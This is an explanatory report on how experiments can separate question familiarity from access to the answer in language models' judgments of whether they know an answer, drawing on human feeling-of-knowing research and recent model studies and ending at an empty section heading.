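# Experiments that separate familiarity with a question from access to its answer in language models' judgments of what they know

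## The two things a "yes, I know that" can rest on

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. This training lets it answer many factual questions, as well as questions about its own knowledge. For example, a user can ask whether the model knows who wrote a certain book before asking for the author's name. The reply is a *knowledge judgment*, a statement, made before answering, of whether one can answer correctly. If a program could rely on this judgment, it would search the web or pass the question to a stronger model only when the reply was "no".

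Psychologists have studied people's judgments of what they know since the 1960s. Much of this work deals with the problem that a person may say "yes" either because the answer is in memory or only because the question contains names they have often heard. Researchers have recently begun to adapt these experiments to language models.

### One question, asked two ways

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" as an example question. Given the question alone, the model produces a name, which the experimenter marks right or wrong. To get a judgment, the experimenter puts the question inside a fixed prompt, "Can you answer this question correctly?" The model then produces "yes" or "no", and the experimenter records the judgment score J, the probability of "yes" divided by the summed probabilities of "yes" and "no". The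 two results can disagree. A model can say "yes" and then name Charlotte Brontë, or say "no" and still name Jane Austen when given the question alone.

Psychologists call the question, or the words in it, the *cue*, because it prompts the search for an answer. They call the correct answer the *target*. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, give the example of the cue "What is the capital of Australia?" and the target Canberra.

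Psychologists use *feeling of knowing* for a person's judgment that they know, or would recognise, an answer they have not produced. In Hart's (1965) *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, people tried to answer general-knowledge questions, predicted whether they would recognise the answers they had failed to recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were fairly accurate in both experiments, which had 22 and 16 participants.

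Fu and colleagues apply the term to models in a "functional" sense, as a label for the yes/no behaviour, without claiming that a model feels anything. The shared term obscures a difference in procedure. Hart's participants judged only the questions they had already failed to answer, and were then tested on whether they could recognise the answer. In the newer experiments, a model judges every question, including easy ones, and is tested on whether it can produce the answer.

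A knowledge judgment also differs from confidence in an answer already given. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) takes this distinction from Nelson and Narens's theory of memory. In that theory, a person decides whether to start searching at all from a quick preliminary feeling, before they have a candidate answer. If they find a candidate, they use a separate confidence judgment to decide whether to give it or keep looking.

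Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens (words or word pieces) of its own answer. On questions about film directors and song performers, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence when they often appeared in the same Wikipedia documents as the name in the question. The pattern was mostly absent on questions about basketball players' birthplaces. Because this measure applies to an answer the model has already given, the finding doesn't show what a "yes" rests on when the model has not answered yet.

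Familiarity and access to the answer are harder to separate in reasoning models, which can work on a question before judging whether they know the answer. When Fu and colleagues showed a model increasingly long portions of its own work on mathematics problems, its judgments separated the problems it got right from those it got wrong much better than when it saw only the question. A clean test of the preliminary judgment therefore has to ask for "yes" or "no" before the model starts reasoning.

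### Three accounts of where the judgment comes from

On the *direct-access account*, a knowledge judgment comes from checking whether the answer is stored. Hart supposed that people have an internal monitor that can detect that an item is in memory even while they are failing to retrieve it, which would spare them from searching for things that are not there. Koriat (1993) rejects this idea in *How Do We Know That We Know?* but illustrates it with a computer disk's directory of file names, which lets a user check that a file exists without opening it.

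Nelson and colleagues describe a graded version, in which *s* is the strength of the association between cue and target, *R* is the strength needed for recall, and *F* is the lower strength needed for a feeling of knowing.

- If *s* > *R*, the person recalls the target.
- If *F* < *s* < *R*, the person fails to recall it but feels that they know it.
- If *s* < *F*, the person fails and feels that they do not know it.

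Nobody can measure *s* directly in a person, which Nelson and colleagues consider the main weakness of the idea. An experimenter can get closer with a model, for instance by teaching it a fact a known number of times. In either version, the stored target itself causes the judgment, so the familiarity of the question's words should make no difference.

On the *cue-familiarity account*, people judge whether they are likely to know an answer by how familiar the question is, without using the answer itself (the target). Somebody who has heard of Australia all their life feels that they ought to know its capital, whether or not "Canberra" is in their memory. Nelson and colleagues already had a hint of this from earlier work, in which merely repeating a question, or adding alternative wording, raised the feeling of knowing for an answer people could not recall.

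*Koriat's accessibility account* starts from the attempt to answer. Trying to recall something brings up partial material, such as a first letter, a related fact or a competing name. Koriat proposes that the judgment depends on how much of this material comes to mind and how easily or vividly it comes, and that people have no direct way to tell which of it is correct. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, people asked which Union general won the battle of Gettysburg tend to feel strongly that they know, but think of a wrong name, such as Grant or Sherman, instead of Meade. On Koriat's account, recalling "Grant" is enough to produce that feeling, whereas on a direct-access account it would have to come from a stored "Meade".

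Koriat uses a simplified rule to explain how people's judgments of what they know can be useful even if they rest only on how much comes to mind. The rule is to say "yes" if any answer comes to mind and "no" if none does. Suppose a person takes two tests of 100 questions and would get 30 right on each. On the first test, another 5 questions bring up a wrong answer and 65 bring up nothing, so the rule gives 35 yeses, of which 30 are correct. On the second, 60 questions bring up a wrong answer and 10 bring up nothing, so the rule gives 90 yeses, of which still only 30 are correct. The person knows the same amount and uses the same rule on both tests, yet their self-knowledge looks excellent on the first and poor on the second. Koriat argues that human memory usually resembles the first test, because a stored item is far more likely to bring up something true than something false.

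Koriat's account may not carry over to language models, because many of them will produce some answer to almost any question. Testing it on a model therefore requires another measure of how much "comes to mind", such as whether repeated attempts give the same answer.

Both accounts can be true. *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016) describes one model in which cue familiarity shapes the feeling of knowing at first and partial knowledge adjusts it as the search continues. In another, "I know" rests on partial recovery of the target and "I don't know" on an unfamiliar cue. The paper's experiment complicates Koriat's version, because additional correct fragments went with stronger feelings of knowing, but wrong fragments beyond the first did not.

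### Two senses of "accessibility"

The literature uses "accessibility" for two quantities that can diverge, and papers on language models mostly do not use the term in Koriat's sense.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can access a fact it has stored, judging access only by whether it answers correctly. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduces it when given its original passage, cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model usually answers four differently worded questions about it, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. The strongest of the 13 models they tested had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

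Koriat's *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995) defines a question's accessibility as its tendency to bring up answers, whether or not they are correct. The Gettysburg question is highly accessible by this measure, but barely accessible if only correct answers count.

Fu and colleagues found that a model's judgment of its answers can be high even when it fails to produce the right one. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. On the 840 questions where the wrong answers were most scattered, the average judgment score was 0.41. On the 31 where the model gave almost the same wrong answer every time, it was 0.81. This fits Koriat's account only loosely, because the model had already been trained to judge its own answers, the correlation over all the questions was modest (0.24), and agreement among answers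 is only a stand-in for the amount of information that comes to mind.

In this report, *answer accessibility* means how readily a model can produce the correct answer, measured by its accuracy over repeated attempts. *Koriat's accessibility* means the amount of information that comes to mind, right or wrong. A fact can be stored without being accessible in either sense. A model that could read off what it has stored would therefore say "yes" to some facts that it then fails to recall, so even perfect direct access would not give perfect judgments.

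### Why ordinary test questions cannot separate the accounts

If a model says "yes" mostly to the trivia questions it goes on to answer correctly, its judgments could rest on access to the answers or only on familiarity with the names in the questions. A standard set of trivia questions doesn't separate the two well, because names that appear often in the training text are more familiar to the model, and the model also tends to know more about them.

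*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares two indicators of a name's familiarity, its Wikipedia page views and the probability a model gives to the name when it stands alone. Across 22 models, the average rank correlation between them was 0.70 (1 would mean the same ordering, 0 no relation), ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examines knowledge by sorting the subjects of factual questions into three bands of popularity. Answers were correct in 5% of cases in the lowest band and 52% in the highest.

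These figures show how accurate a judgment can be when it is based only on the name in a question. A rule could ignore what is being asked and say "yes" whenever the name is popular and "no" whenever it is obscure. On 100 questions from the top band and 100 from the bottom, it would judge 52 of the popular ones and 95 of the obscure ones correctly. That is 147 out of 200, or nearly three quarters, without access to any answer.

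There is some direct evidence that models' reports about themselves rely on fame. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked models which of two names they recognised better and built a ranking from the replies. A model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of 36 models knew the names, but was almost unrelated to the model's own record on the entities it demonstrably knew. The finding is suggestive, but recognising a name is vaguer than being able to answer a particular question about it, and comparing only names the model already knows probably leaves less variation to detect.

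The problem is tractable because being familiar with a name is different from knowing a particular fact about its owner. When Ni and colleagues compared several kinds of frequency, the best predictor of a correct answer was how often the name in the question and the correct answer appeared in the same documents, not how popular either was. A name can be common even when a particular fact about its owner appears nowhere. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own measure of familiarity, since a model can register that somebody exists without holding any facts that bear on the answer. Questions therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether the model is familiar with the name and whether it knows the answer.

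| | Answer known | Answer unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | What was the shoe size of the man who assassinated Abraham Lincoln? |
| **Unfamiliar name** | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? (Oasis) | Who wrote *The Salt Ledgers of Orvane*? (an invented title) |

The shoe-size question comes from Nelson and colleagues and the Boardwalk question from Calderon and colleagues. A question's cell depends on the model. The Boardwalk question belongs at the bottom left only if the model has rarely encountered the club's name but can still produce "Oasis", so an experimenter has to check both conditions for each model.

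Every account predicts "yes" in the top-left cell and "no" in the bottom-right, so questions from these cells, however many are used, cannot show which account is true. The informative cells are the two where familiarity and knowledge differ. When the name is familiar but the answer is unknown, cue familiarity should produce "yes" and direct access "no". These predictions reverse when the name is unfamiliar but the answer is known. Ordinary test sets contain few questions of this second kind. Of the 200 in the example above, 48 have a popular name and a wrong answer, and just 5 have an obscure name and a right one.

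Questions for the informative cells have to be chosen with care. Nelson and colleagues point out that a person may remember Ford's Theatre, April 1865 and the assassin's broken leg, and still have no feeling of knowing the assassin's shoe size. This may not count against cue familiarity, because hardly anybody knows the shoe size of a historical figure, and the wording alone gives this away. A model could say "no" because questions of that type are nearly always unanswerable, without using anything it has stored about this man. A fairer test asks about a familiar person but requests an ordinary detail, such as a birthplace, that the model does not know.

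Koriat's account needs a distinction that the table leaves out. In the bottom-left cell it makes the same prediction as direct access, because the right answer comes to mind. In the top-right cell its prediction depends on whether other answers come to mind. The Gettysburg question brings up Grant and Sherman, so Koriat's account predicts "yes", as the cue-familiarity account does. Nelson and colleagues' other example, President Reagan's telephone number, contains a name at least as famous, but no candidate number comes to mind, so Koriat's account predicts "no" while the cue-familiarity account still predicts "yes".

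## How psychologists separated the two in people

Psychologists designed experiments to separate familiarity from knowledge. They used general-knowledge questions, arithmetic problems or newly learned word pairs, varied either how often people had seen the cue or how well they could recall the target, and observed how this affected people's judgments of what they knew.

### Priming the words of a question

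Lynne Reder, the psychologist who first proposed the cue-familiarity account, tested it in 1987. Participants began by judging how common various words were. Some of these words then appeared in general-knowledge questions, and participants had to decide very quickly whether they could answer. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that seeing the words beforehand made people readier to say they could answer, with no matching rise in how often they recalled or recognised the answer.

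Direct access predicts no such rise, because judging how common the words "capital" and "Australia" are teaches nobody anything about Canberra.

Familiarity also affects how people decide that they don't know something. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) and Klin, Guzman and Levine (1997) asked participants questions they could not answer. When a question was more familiar, participants took longer to say "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know. Unfamiliarity itself seems to lead people to say "don't know" quickly.

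A recurring problem with priming in this literature is that seeing a word beforehand may bring more to mind as well as make the word feel more familiar. Brown and Bradley (1985) found that people felt surer of recognising the capital of a US state after seeing the names of other cities in that state. The names may have made the state more familiar, or they may have given people a candidate answer, such as Pittsburgh for the capital of Pennsylvania (which is Harrisburg). Koriat's accessibility account predicts that having a candidate answer would also make people surer. Priming a question's words therefore gives evidence against direct access, but it can leave open whether the familiarity account or the accessibility account is right.

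### Arithmetic problems with familiar parts

Arithmetic gives an experimenter tighter control, because people can practise the parts of a problem without ever seeing the whole problem. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on two-digit multiplication problems such as 23 × 27, repeating some of them many times. Before working on each problem, participants had less than 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They had to answer quickly if they chose "retrieve", but had much longer if they chose "calculate". Choosing "retrieve" earned extra money only if the answer was correct, so people had a reason to judge carefully.

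Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw a complete problem separately from how often they saw its parts. The judgments at first seemed to rise with knowledge of the answers, but the frequency of the parts predicted them better than that knowledge did. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's example, practice on 25 + 39 made people more likely to feel that they knew 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, although they had never seen either problem in the experiment.

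The problem 25 × 39 is particularly useful because both numbers are familiar but the answer (975) is almost certainly not in memory. Its answer also isn't obviously something nobody remembers, unlike an assassin's shoe size. If people judged by direct access to the answer, they would choose "calculate", but they leaned towards "retrieve".

The old answer, 64, might come to mind when a person sees 25 and 39 together and produce the feeling, as in Koriat's account, even though the answer is wrong. A later experiment by Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) makes this less likely, because judgments still rose with the number of earlier exposures when people did not have enough time to find the answer. Something may still have come to mind in that time, but probably not a complete answer.

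Schunn and colleagues also note that factors unrelated to the problem influence the judgment. In Reder's earlier work, people were more inclined to search their memory when retrieval had succeeded on other problems, or when the experimenter had told them that retrieval was more likely to work. An experimenter who changes both the wording of the instructions and the familiarity of the cue can't tell which one affected the judgment.

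### Changing the cue and the target in one experiment

Reder's two methods change only the cue, but Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) also changed the target in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. In their first two experiments, participants learned pairs of words, and the first word of each pair later served as the cue for the second, the target. Participants either read the target or generated it themselves, and generating a word makes it easier to recall later. Separately, half of the cue words had already appeared in a task where participants rated words for pleasantness. Participants then predicted how well they would later do on the targets they could not recall.

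| What the experimenters changed | Recall of the target | Feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants rated the cue word for pleasantness beforehand | No effect | Higher |
| Participants generated the target instead of reading it | Higher | No effect |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, because each change affected one measure but not the other. It is stronger evidence than Reder's result alone. A defender of direct access could explain why priming raises judgments but not recall by arguing that recall is the less sensitive measure, but that wouldn't explain why another change affects recall but not judgments. A single underlying quantity, such as the strength of the link between cue and target, should move both measures in the same direction.

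The experiment in the second row has a weakness, because participants judged only the pairs they had failed to recall, and generating the targets changed which pairs those were. Suppose that the links between words people merely read are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in strength, and that people recall any target whose link is stronger than 60. The pairs they fail to recall then range from 0 to 60, with an average of 30. If generating a target adds 20 to every link, the strengths range from 20 to 120, and the pairs people fail to recall range from 20 to 60, with an average of 40. The average among the judged pairs rises by only 10, so even if judgments tracked strength, the effect would be half as large as the actual change in strength, and easier to miss. Asking for a judgment on every pair, recalled or not, avoids this problem.

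In the third experiment, Schwartz and Metcalfe used general-information questions and did the priming after people had first tried to recall the answer. This time, priming the target raised judgments too. In a fourth experiment, which they designed to fix problems in the third, target priming had no effect, while cue priming again raised judgments. Priming the target after a failed recall attempt could distort the judgment, because a person who has just failed to name the capital of Australia and then sees "Canberra" in another task may notice that it is the answer. The person would then be reporting a discovery rather than a feeling about an unrecalled word.

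Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) varied exposure to the cue separately from recall of the target. Their participants studied two lists of word pairs, one after the other, and the experimenters varied what the lists had in common. The words in this table are illustrations.

| First list | Second list | Times the person sees the cue | Times the person sees the second list's target |
|---|---|---|---|
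| table–horse | table–horse | 2 | 2 |
| table–horse | table–pony | 2 | 1 |
| table–horse | table–river | 2 | 1 |
| table–horse | window–river | 1 | 1 |

In both the third and fourth rows, people see the pair containing "river" once. But in the third row they have already learned a different partner for "table", which tends to interfere with memory for the new one. If the feeling of knowing depends on how well people can retrieve "river", their judgment should be no higher in the third row than in the fourth, and probably lower. If it depends on how familiar the cue is, their judgment should be higher in the third row.

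When people failed to recall a word from the second list, they gave higher judgments if its cue had appeared in both lists. Repeating the target across the lists instead of the cue did not raise judgments. Judgments did not follow how memorable the targets were in any of the four experiments.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people sense the strength of the correct answer. It is weaker evidence against Koriat's account, because somebody who has learned "table–horse" is likely to think of "horse" on seeing "table", and Koriat holds that a wrong word adds to the feeling as much as a right one. In one of the experiments the two accounts made the same predictions. In another, Koriat and Levy-Sadot note, the priming that raised judgments also led people to produce more answers, both correct and incorrect.

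### Counting what comes to mind

To test his account, Koriat needed a measure of how much came to mind, including the parts that were wrong, and earlier work had not supplied one. Blake (1973) had people memorise three letters and then report three, guessing where necessary. Their judgments were positive 32% of the time when none of the letters was right and 73% of the time when two were. Since everybody had to report three letters, Blake could count only how many were correct. In his 1993 paper, Koriat objects that this makes the explanation circular. People could use the number of correct letters only if they already knew which ones were correct, and that is the ability the theory was supposed to explain.

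His own experiment let people report as many letters as they liked. Thirty students each completed 40 trials. On each trial, a string of four consonants, such as FKDR, appeared for one second. Participants then spent most of the next 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, to prevent rehearsal, before reporting any letters they remembered. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter lost them all the points for that trial. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, their chances of picking out the string from eight alternatives, and took that test. The seven wrong alternatives reused letters evenly, so participants could not identify the right string by seeing which letters occurred most often.

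| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean judgment (0–100) | Correct on the recognition test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Guessing would give 12.5% on the recognition test, so people who reported no letters had no information about the answer. People's judgments of what they knew rose with the number of letters they reported.

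Koriat compared every pair of groups of trials that had the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. If people sensed only correct information, extra wrong letters should not strengthen their feeling of knowing. Yet judgments were higher with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, while recognition was lower in 15 of 19. On two trials a participant reported four wrong letters, and both times they were the whole string from the previous trial. The average judgment on those two trials was 90.

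Although wrong letters inflated the feeling of knowing, people's judgments were still fairly accurate because 88.8% of the letters they reported were right. Within each person, judgments correlated with recognition at 0.55 on average (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The number of letters reported, right or wrong, correlated with recognition at 0.58, so counting letters would have predicted the test results about as well as the judgments did.

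Koriat had already found misleading judgments in a 1976 study in which people matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs from unrelated languages. Their ratings correlated positively with accuracy on items that most people matched correctly, but negatively on items that most people got wrong.

Koriat did not control how many letters came to mind. He sorted the trials afterwards by how many letters people had reported, and the scoring gave people a reason to hold back any letter they were unsure of. Someone who felt strongly that they remembered the string would then have reported more letters because of that feeling. The experiment does rule out a feeling that responds only to correct information, since the feeling also rose with the number of wrong letters. It is less decisive on whether the letters produced the feeling or the feeling led people to report more letters.

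### Varying familiarity and accessibility independently

Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the two remaining accounts into one process. In their model, a familiar cue gives the person an early feeling of knowing, which makes a search of memory seem worthwhile. The search then brings up candidate answers, which strengthen the feeling. When the cue is unfamiliar, the person hardly searches, so the number of candidates available should have little effect on the feeling.

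Two questions about American universities suggested the idea. When a group of Israeli participants was asked which state Yale is in, none answered correctly, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 0.45 on average, when the true figure was 0.08. Another group, asked about the College of William and Mary, offered no answers and felt, correctly, that they did not know. Both questions have 50 possible answers, but only the more familiar name got people to start trying them out.

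The experiments used questions in sets of four. Each set crossed a familiar or unfamiliar subject with an answer category in which people could name few or many members.

| | Few candidates | Many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar subject** | Who was the choreographer of the ballet "Swan Lake"? | Who composed the music for the ballet "Swan Lake"? |
| **Unfamiliar subject** | Who was the choreographer of the ballet "The Legend of Joseph"? | Who composed the music for the ballet "The Legend of Joseph"? |

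Before the experiment, separate groups of students rated how familiar the questions' subjects sounded, from 1 to 10, and listed as many members of each category as they could in 40 seconds. Familiar subjects averaged 8.99 and unfamiliar ones 2.75. Students listed about 7 members of the large categories and 2 of the small ones. The researchers used data on how many people answered each question correctly to pick 18 sets whose four questions were about equally hard.

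In the first experiment, 40 students tried to answer each question and then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, from 25% (guessing) to 100%. The questions were very hard, and students offered an answer only 12.4% of the time. About a quarter of those answers were right. Estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45% for large categories and 38% for small ones. Category size mattered much more when the subject was familiar, and its effect for unfamiliar subjects fell just short of statistical significance.

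Students' correct answers showed the same pattern, despite the effort to match the questions. A supporter of direct access could therefore argue that judgments were higher where the answer was more often in memory. To address this objection, Koriat and Levy-Sadot reexamined the eight sets in which nobody had answered any of the four questions correctly. Judgments on those sets followed the same pattern.

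That is good evidence, though perhaps not as conclusive as they take it to be. Hart's internal monitor is meant to detect answers that people cannot recall, so a recall score of zero doesn't prove that the answer is missing from memory. The recognition test provides much of the missing evidence. Across all the questions, students picked the right option 27.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They did best, at 32.4%, on questions with an unfamiliar subject and a small category, where their judgments were lowest. The test showed no sign that a monitor was detecting stored answers.

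The size of a category is also an imperfect measure of how much comes to mind. Most people know of several composers but hardly any choreographers. They may rate the composer question higher because they reason that composers are the kind of people they have heard of, without any names coming to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot allow for some influence of this sort, suggesting that questions about large categories set off more associations as people read them, before any deliberate search.

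They needed that suggestion to explain what happened when people had to answer fast. In the second pair of experiments, participants read each question and chose whether it would count towards their score on a later two-option test. They gained a point for each right answer to an accepted question and lost a point for each wrong one. Some had to wait 10 seconds before choosing, while others chose as soon as they had read the question.

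| When people replied | "Yes" to familiar subjects | "Yes" to unfamiliar subjects | "Yes" to large categories | "Yes" to small categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds | 69.5% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 40.4% |
| At once (2.2 seconds on average) | 60.3% | 21.9% | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| At once, under more pressure (1.7 seconds) | 67.8% | 35.2% | 55.4% | 47.6% |

Familiarity made a difference of more than 30 percentage points in every row. Category size made a difference of about 17 points after the long wait and 8 under the most pressure, although the model had predicted little or no effect on the fast judgments. As the model predicted, the interaction between familiarity and category size appeared after 10 seconds but not in either fast condition. However, the difference between the slow and fast conditions was not itself statistically significant, and the interaction in the slow condition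 disappeared when the authors analysed the data by question instead of by person. The evidence that familiarity matters a great deal, however long people have, is strong and repeated, while the evidence for the claim about timing is much weaker.

In these experiments, people's "yes" answers were almost useless for predicting how they would do on the test. Students who waited 10 seconds said "yes" to about 70% of the questions with familiar subjects, but the group as a whole then chose the right option only 44.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The wrong option was the one that students in the first experiment had chosen most often, which helps explain this low score.

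In work on word lists, having many candidates had the opposite effect. Schreiber and Nelson (1998) found that cues linked to more targets gave lower feelings of knowing, as if the candidates were competing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot call the conflict a puzzle and do not resolve it.

### Imaginary animals

Experimenters who use real questions have to guess what participants already knew. Schwartz and Smith (1997) avoided this by teaching people about imaginary animals, which let them control how much each participant learned. Participants studied different amounts of information about the animals and later tried to recall their names. The researchers measured tip-of-the-tongue states, a strong form of the feeling of knowing in which the missing word seems about to come to mind.

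People reported more of these states for animals they had learned more about when the extra information was pictures, but not when it was facts about diet and size. Koriat's account in its simplest form does not predict this difference, because it is based on how much comes to mind. Pictures may come to mind more easily or vividly, which his account allows for, but the measure would then have to capture vividness as well as amount.

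The study also varied how familiar the cue was. Extra information raised the number of tip-of-the-tongue states only when the cue was *unfamiliar*, which conflicts with Koriat and Levy-Sadot's result. They report the disagreement and say that they do not know the reason. The conflict may not mean much, because the studies differ in many ways. This one used invented animals and measured a rare, intense state, while theirs used real ballets and percentage estimates. Still, it is a reason to be careful with the idea that familiarity acts first and accessibility follows, which has support from one laboratory's set of questions and a contrary result from another's.

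### Rules that carry over to models

An experimenter who wants to learn what a judgment rests on should change either the familiarity of the cue or access to the target, and keep the other constant. This is difficult because priming a name can also bring its associations to mind. Experimenters can record which wrong answers people give, as well as how often they are right, to avoid mistaking an increase in candidate answers for an effect of familiarity. They can also change something that adds no content. Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard (1990) varied how clearly a word appeared on the screen, and this affected whether people thought they had seen it before. Koriat and Levy-Sadot think that such a change probably adds familiarity without adding associations.

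Experimenters also have to measure familiarity within the question. Whittlesea and Williams (2000) found that made-up words that felt familiar on their own could feel new in certain contexts, so a rating of a name by itself may be a poor guide to how familiar the whole question feels.

Recall must also stay the same when the cue changes. Koriat and Levy-Sadot found that matching questions on recall beforehand isn't enough. Only 10 or 11 people had answered each question in their preliminary study. With so few, one or two people who happen to know the answer can make a question about an unfamiliar subject look easier than it is, and such questions are the most likely to pass as a match for questions about familiar subjects. When a new group answers the questions, the difference in recall reappears. Experimenters can guard against this by measuring recall again in every condition of the experiment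 itself. This is easier with a language model than with people, since the experimenter can ask the same question many times and keep only the questions on which the model's accuracy did not change.

Finally, the judgment should come before the answer, and it should cover every question. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's first experiment, judgments averaged 77% after people had written down an answer and 37% after they had left a blank, so a judgment made at that point is largely a response to having found something. Asking only about failures causes a different problem. Koriat's example is a question about the tiny principality between France and Spain. If a person says "Andorra", the experimenter traditionally moves on to the next question. If the person says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognise the right answer, and the person can infer from this that they were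 wrong. With a model, the experimenter can collect the judgment and the answer in separate runs, so that the model reads neither while producing the other.

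## Asking a model what it knows and scoring the reply

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) test models on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They put each question to a model twice, in separate contexts. The first prompt asks the factual question and tells the model to reply with keywords. The second asks whether the model knows the answer and tells it to reply "Yes" if it knows and is sure, and "No" if it doesn't know or is uncertain.

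Asking a question and asking whether the model knows the answer in the same context would spoil the results. A model that has just written "Jane Austen" would be judging an answer it can read, and one that has just written "no" may decline a question it would otherwise have got right. With separate contexts the two replies can contradict each other, and the experimenter wants to count those contradictions. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, an untrained model correctly answered "lignite" when they asked directly which type of coal is brown and fibrous, but claimed ignorance when "Do you know the answer?" came first.

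The prompt in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* forbids calculation, step-by-step reasoning and partial answers, so that the model gives its judgment before it starts reasoning. An experimenter can enforce the ban by allowing only a one-word reply and switching off any hidden reasoning.

### Marking the answers

The usual way to get an answer is greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token. This gives one answer per question, either right or wrong, and Fu and colleagues compare their judgment scores with these answers. Another way is to draw many answers with some randomness and count how many are right. *When to Trust Context* (2025) describes drawing 32 answers per question and calling a fact "highly known" if at least 85% are correct and "maybe known" if at least 30% but less than 85% are.

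Generating a single greedy answer takes little compute, and the result is close to what a user would see. But under this method, a question the model never gets right receives the same score as one it gets right 45% of the time. This matters when an experimenter changes a question's familiarity and has to show that access to the answer stayed the same. Accuracy over repeated samples could fall from 95% to 60% without changing the greedy answer.

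Sampling detects such a fall, but 32 answers are too few to measure accuracy precisely on a single question. If the true accuracy is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and reducing that to 2.5 points takes 400 answers. Averaging over many questions takes fewer answers per question. A sensible compromise is to score the judgments against greedy answers and use samples to choose the questions and check accuracy in each condition.

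The marking rule matters too. Fu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 47% on TriviaQA when only exact matches counted and 67% when a larger model decided whether the answer matched. These figures come from separate set-ups, so the marking may not explain the whole gap. But when a strict rule marks a good answer wrong, it also makes a justified "yes" look like a mistake.

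### A word or a probability

The experimenter can record the judgment as the word the model produces or as the judgment score J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). The word is available from any model, including commercial ones whose probabilities are hidden, and it is what a program would act on. Park and colleagues also prefer the word to a rating scale because people tend to choose ratings near the middle of a scale.

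A one-word reply, however, hides most changes in J. If priming raises J from 0.70 to 0.90, the reply is "yes" both times. Measuring J directly would show the effect and let the experimenter rank questions instead of sorting them into two groups.

J can mislead because it ignores every reply except "yes" and "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.01, J is 0.75, even though 96% of the time the model would start answering the question instead of judging whether it knows the answer. Experimenters should therefore report the sum of the two probabilities alongside J.

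### Higher judgments and better judgments

The scoring starts from two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of "yes" among the questions the model answers correctly, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of "yes" among those it answers wrongly. Psychologists call the factual question the type 1 task and the judgment of one's own answers the type 2 task, and *type 2 d′* ("d-prime") measures how far apart the two rates are:

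d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z-score of a proportion is the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If a model says "yes" as often when it is wrong as when it is right, d′ is 0. Park and colleagues treat d′ values around 0.5 as low, around 1 as moderate and above 2.5 as nearly perfect.

This invented example has 100 questions that a model gets right and 100 that it gets wrong.

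| | "Yes" on the 100 right | "Yes" on the 100 wrong | All "yes" replies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 16 | 66 | 0.99 |
| Judgments rise | 84 | 50 | 134 | 0.99 |
| Discrimination improves | 60 | 6 | 66 | 1.81 |

In the second row the model says "yes" twice as often but is no better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't, so reporting only d′ would hide the change. In the third row it is much better at telling them apart, but an experimenter who reported only the number of "yes" replies would miss this because that number is the same as at the start.

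Both numbers are needed because the accounts make predictions about both. If familiarity drives the judgment, priming the words of every question should produce results like those in the second row. Training a model to judge itself better should produce results like those in the third.

A real model has already produced results close to those in the first two rows. Park et al. and Fu et al. both tested Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, and their published figures imply these rates.

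| | "Yes" overall | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 36% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Fu and colleagues | 81% | 88% | 68% | 0.69 |

The model said "yes" more than twice as often in Fu and colleagues' test as in Park and colleagues', with almost the same discrimination. The wording of the prompts probably contributed to the difference, because Park and colleagues told the model to say "yes" only if it was sure, and Fu and colleagues did not. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two groups also marked answers differently and probably used different questions.

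### Gemini 3 Flash and the other untrained models

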